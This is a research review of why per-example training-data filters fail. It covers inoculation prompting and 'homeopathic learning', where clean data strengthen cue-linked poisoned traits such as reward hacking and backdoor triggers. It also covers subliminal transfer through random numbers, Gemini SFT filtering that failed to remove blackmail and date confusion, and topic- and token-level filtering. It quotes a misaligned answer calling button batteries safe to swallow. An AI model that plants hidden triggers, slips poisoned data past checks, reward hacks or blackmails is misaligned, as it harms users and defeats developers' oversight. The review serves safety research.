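Keyword filters, LLM judges and projections onto a trait direction all score each training example separately, and the developer drops the worst ones. This makes sense if an example has roughly the same effect in any dataset. If its effect depends on the other examples, a score based on that example alone will be wrong in some datasets, however good the scoring method is.

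The prompt paired with an answer can change what a model learns from it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour, such as code that cheats on its tests, and added an instruction requesting that behaviour to the training prompts. In four settings, models trained with this technique, called inoculation prompting, learned less of the behaviour without losing much of the skill they were supposed to learn. The technique resembles the original control experiment in which users requested insecure code for teaching. A filter that read only the answers would score them the same with or without the instruction.

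### Clean data that strengthen an effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that harmless examples can bring out the effect of harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, in which the assistant satisfies the stated scoring rule without doing the task properly. In one example, a user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and promises a higher score for a higher share of technical terms, so the assistant replies with just a list of them. Every example had an inoculation prompt, which told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. When the researchers tested the model under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

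They then replaced four-fifths of the reward hacks with the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt. Yet the misalignment rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. In one answer under the inoculation prompt, the model told a user whose four-year-old niece might have swallowed a button battery that such batteries are safe to swallow.

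The exact size of the rise is uncertain. Each figure comes from the stage of training when the model was most misaligned, which raises all of them slightly, and 15.7% is the highest rate among 17 mixtures. However, two mixtures reached that rate, and each figure averages three runs.

Clarke and colleagues call the effect homeopathic learning because the data became more potent when diluted. They found it in three other settings. In each, "poisoned" examples link a behaviour to a cue, and clean examples of the same kind contain neither the behaviour nor the cue.

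- A teacher told to answer only in German writes number lists for a user called Michael. The original model writes the clean lists for other users.
- Michael asks for a bird and gets an archaic name. Other users get names still in use.
- Images of the digits 0 to 4 have a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean images have no such patch and the correct labels.

| Behaviour tested | Cue | Poisoned data only | With clean data | With clean data, cue absent |
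|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | the name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | the name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Classifying a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |
| Misaligned answers | inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

More training doesn't explain the German result, since training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. The persona figures are probably too high, because a person rechecked 220 answers that the judge had counted and found a coherent nineteenth-century character in only 55.5% of them. But the rest often contained archaic fragments, and these too appeared only for Michael.

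### How clean data shift the credit

In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the cue (the name Michael) always occur together. A student can therefore fit the data by linking German to number lists, to Michael, or partly to each. The test prompts are ordinary chat that may mention Michael but never ask for numbers, so German will show only to the extent that the student has linked it to Michael.

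Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits data while penalising large coefficients. The penalty represents fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the starting model. They assume that the model represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the name.

For example, let $t$ be the share of the trait that the student credits to the task and $m$ the share it credits to the name. Suppose that fitting the poisoned examples requires $t + m = 1$, and that the penalty is

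$$t^2 + 9m^2.$$

The penalty is 1 when all the credit goes to the task and 9 when it all goes to the name. It is lowest, at 0.9, when $t = 0.9$ and $m = 0.1$. In a chat that mentions Michael but doesn't involve the task, this student would show only a tenth of the trait.

Now add 80 clean examples of the same task, without the name and without any German. On each one, the student predicts an amount $t$ of the trait when the correct amount is 0, which adds an error of $t^2$. The total becomes

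$$81t^2 + 9m^2,$$

and the cheapest split is now $t = 0.1$ and $m = 0.9$. The clean examples have moved most of the credit to the name, although none of them mentions it.

The general formula for the share credited to the cue is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $a$ and $c$ are the penalties on crediting the task and the cue (1 and 9 in the example, which also assumes that $n_p$ is very large). The similarity $q$ runs from 0, if the clean data are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, if they share it exactly.

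The digit classifier gives direct evidence for this account. After training on poisoned data alone, it classified 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, so it had learned to predict the label from the digits' shapes. Adding clean digits to the training data removed this error. The activations of the German students are also consistent with this account. When a student was trained only on poisoned lists, its activations shifted slightly towards German whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael. When a student was trained on the mixture, its activations shifted strongly in that direction for Michael (cosine 0.85) and almost at right angles to it for other names.

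### When the effect appears

The cue is essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in every one. The lack of a cue may explain why dilution usually weakens subliminal learning. Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated it by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher, but no cue separated the two sources, so that teacher's examples contradicted the rest.

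The clean data also have to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% when the clean data were matching tasks, 9.7% when they were general instructions and 6.0% when they were mathematics word problems. Similarity between the clean and poisoned data therefore helps to predict transfer here, but comparing either set with the resulting behaviour would not reveal that similarity.

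The regression predicts both of these conditions, and also that clean data can't help if there are too few poisoned examples. But it doesn't fit other results. According to the formula, poisoned data alone should have almost no effect in any quantity, but Gemma-3-4B learned the German trait from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it. In another experiment, which used number lists from a misaligned teacher, the formula predicts more misalignment from a much larger dataset with more of both kinds of list, but the rate was 26%, compared with 70% for a smaller dataset. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

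All the language-model results come from two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from data built for the experiments. Almost all the runs used LoRA. Even in these experiments, the effect didn't always appear. Risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data, and adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the cue.

A content filter could still remove the reward hacks, since their faults are obvious. The experiment undermines a different check, in which a developer trains a trial model on the suspicious examples alone, finds little change and returns them to the dataset. Influence estimates have a related weakness, because they measure an example's effect around one set of trained weights, and those weights depend on the rest of the data.

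The same thing could happen by accident when a company trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of these was a legal model with an unwanted trait, legal questions could act as the cue and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only on legal questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source before mixing such data, but they haven't tested this.

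### Random numbers without a teacher

In the German experiment, the poisoned lists came from a model with the trait. Long and Paulo instead took 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled the replies with integers that a computer drew at random from 0 to 999. These replies can't contain a hidden message about animals, because nothing with a preference produced them.

They first trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, on all the numbers. Next, they estimated how much each number influenced whether the model names a target animal rather than one of 16 others. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss, so the model still read those numbers but was not trained to predict them.

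Training on all the numbers barely changed how often the model named elephants. Leaving out the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly away from elephants raised the rate from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the 27% that pushed most strongly towards them lowered it almost to zero, and leaving out a random selection made little difference. The procedure that raised the rate for elephants also raised it from 2% to 54% for cats and from 4% to 45% for wolves, but the rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed. Each result is an average of five training runs.

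Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by influence, divided them into tenths, and left out one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% along the ranking, so a few special numbers don't account for this effect. The full dataset seems to contain many small influences for and against elephants, which roughly cancel unless one side is left out.

Scoring numbers individually works here, unlike in homeopathic learning, but the scores apply only to one model at one stage of training. When Long and Paulo calculated the scores from the original model instead of the trained one, leaving out the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%, however many they left out. The best numbers to leave out also differ between models, and even between training seeds, so no list of pro-elephant numbers could serve as a general filter.

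Long and Paulo describe their note as preliminary. They expect the results to hold up but are unsure why the method works. It works best in models that treat each number as a single token. An ordinary filter probably wouldn't create a preference this way by accident, since leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect.

### Filters on a production model

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe Google DeepMind's attempts to filter supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for Gemini. Removing responses with an undesirable property often did surprisingly little to remove that property from the trained model.

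One study examined three traits in a version of Gemini trained only with SFT: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. By comparing Gemini's post-training with that of the open model Olmo, the study traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts altogether did not.

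This is hard to explain if each response contributes a fixed amount to the trait, because deleting the responses should then remove their contribution. One possible explanation is that the rest of the teacher's data still teach the trait, while responses from a different teacher counteract it. Engels and Nanda list several others, including mild versions of a trait that a filter misses, subliminal learning, and the model inferring what sort of character would write such responses. They don't know which examples, or which of their features, are responsible. Changing the teacher had less effect on negative emotion. Their post is an informal research update.

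In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) draw a sensible distinction between obvious and faint signals. LLM judges can work well at finding the responsible documents when the behaviour is obvious in them, but the task is much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset, as in distillation. They cite experiments by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed between models through distillation, and note that such transfer can survive removing the documents that obviously show the trait. Their method, GradDiff, can identify the trait in a deliberately poisoned dataset without a description of what to look for.

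### What filtering does prevent

Filtering training data by topic works much better against knowledge than against attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove material related to biological threats. It reports that the suppression was robust to attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. Topic is a good guide here because a model that has read almost nothing about a subject has few other ways to learn its facts, whereas a model can pick up a reckless attitude from advice about almost anything.

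Filtering whole documents can also be too coarse, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents and useful text is lost with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens. Long and Paulo's experiment also left individual tokens out of the loss, but Rathi and Radford choose tokens by subject, which a classifier can recognise without reference to a particular model's weights.

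*DETER* (November 2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, reports that this token-level method removes unwanted knowledge with less damage to other knowledge. The method becomes more effective with scale, and it still works despite errors in the labels if there is enough pretraining. Starting to filter later in pretraining weakens the suppression, so a developer would have to decide early what to exclude.

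Topic can also be informative when scores for single documents are unreliable. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, estimated how strongly documents in OLMo3-7B's pretraining data supported its social and scientific reasoning. The scores for single documents were too noisy to show which parts of the data mattered, so Riedl pooled them into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. The two abilities depended on clearly different groups. Making the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning, harmed the matching ability more than random baselines did, which is partial evidence that the pooled scores reflect real causes.

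Removing a topic from training data offers less protection if a model that already knows the topic writes the data. Clarke and colleagues cite *Beyond owls* (2026), in which Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues used subliminal learning to pass on learned abilities as well as preferences. The filtering experiments don't test this kind of transfer, because their further training used text about the removed topic.
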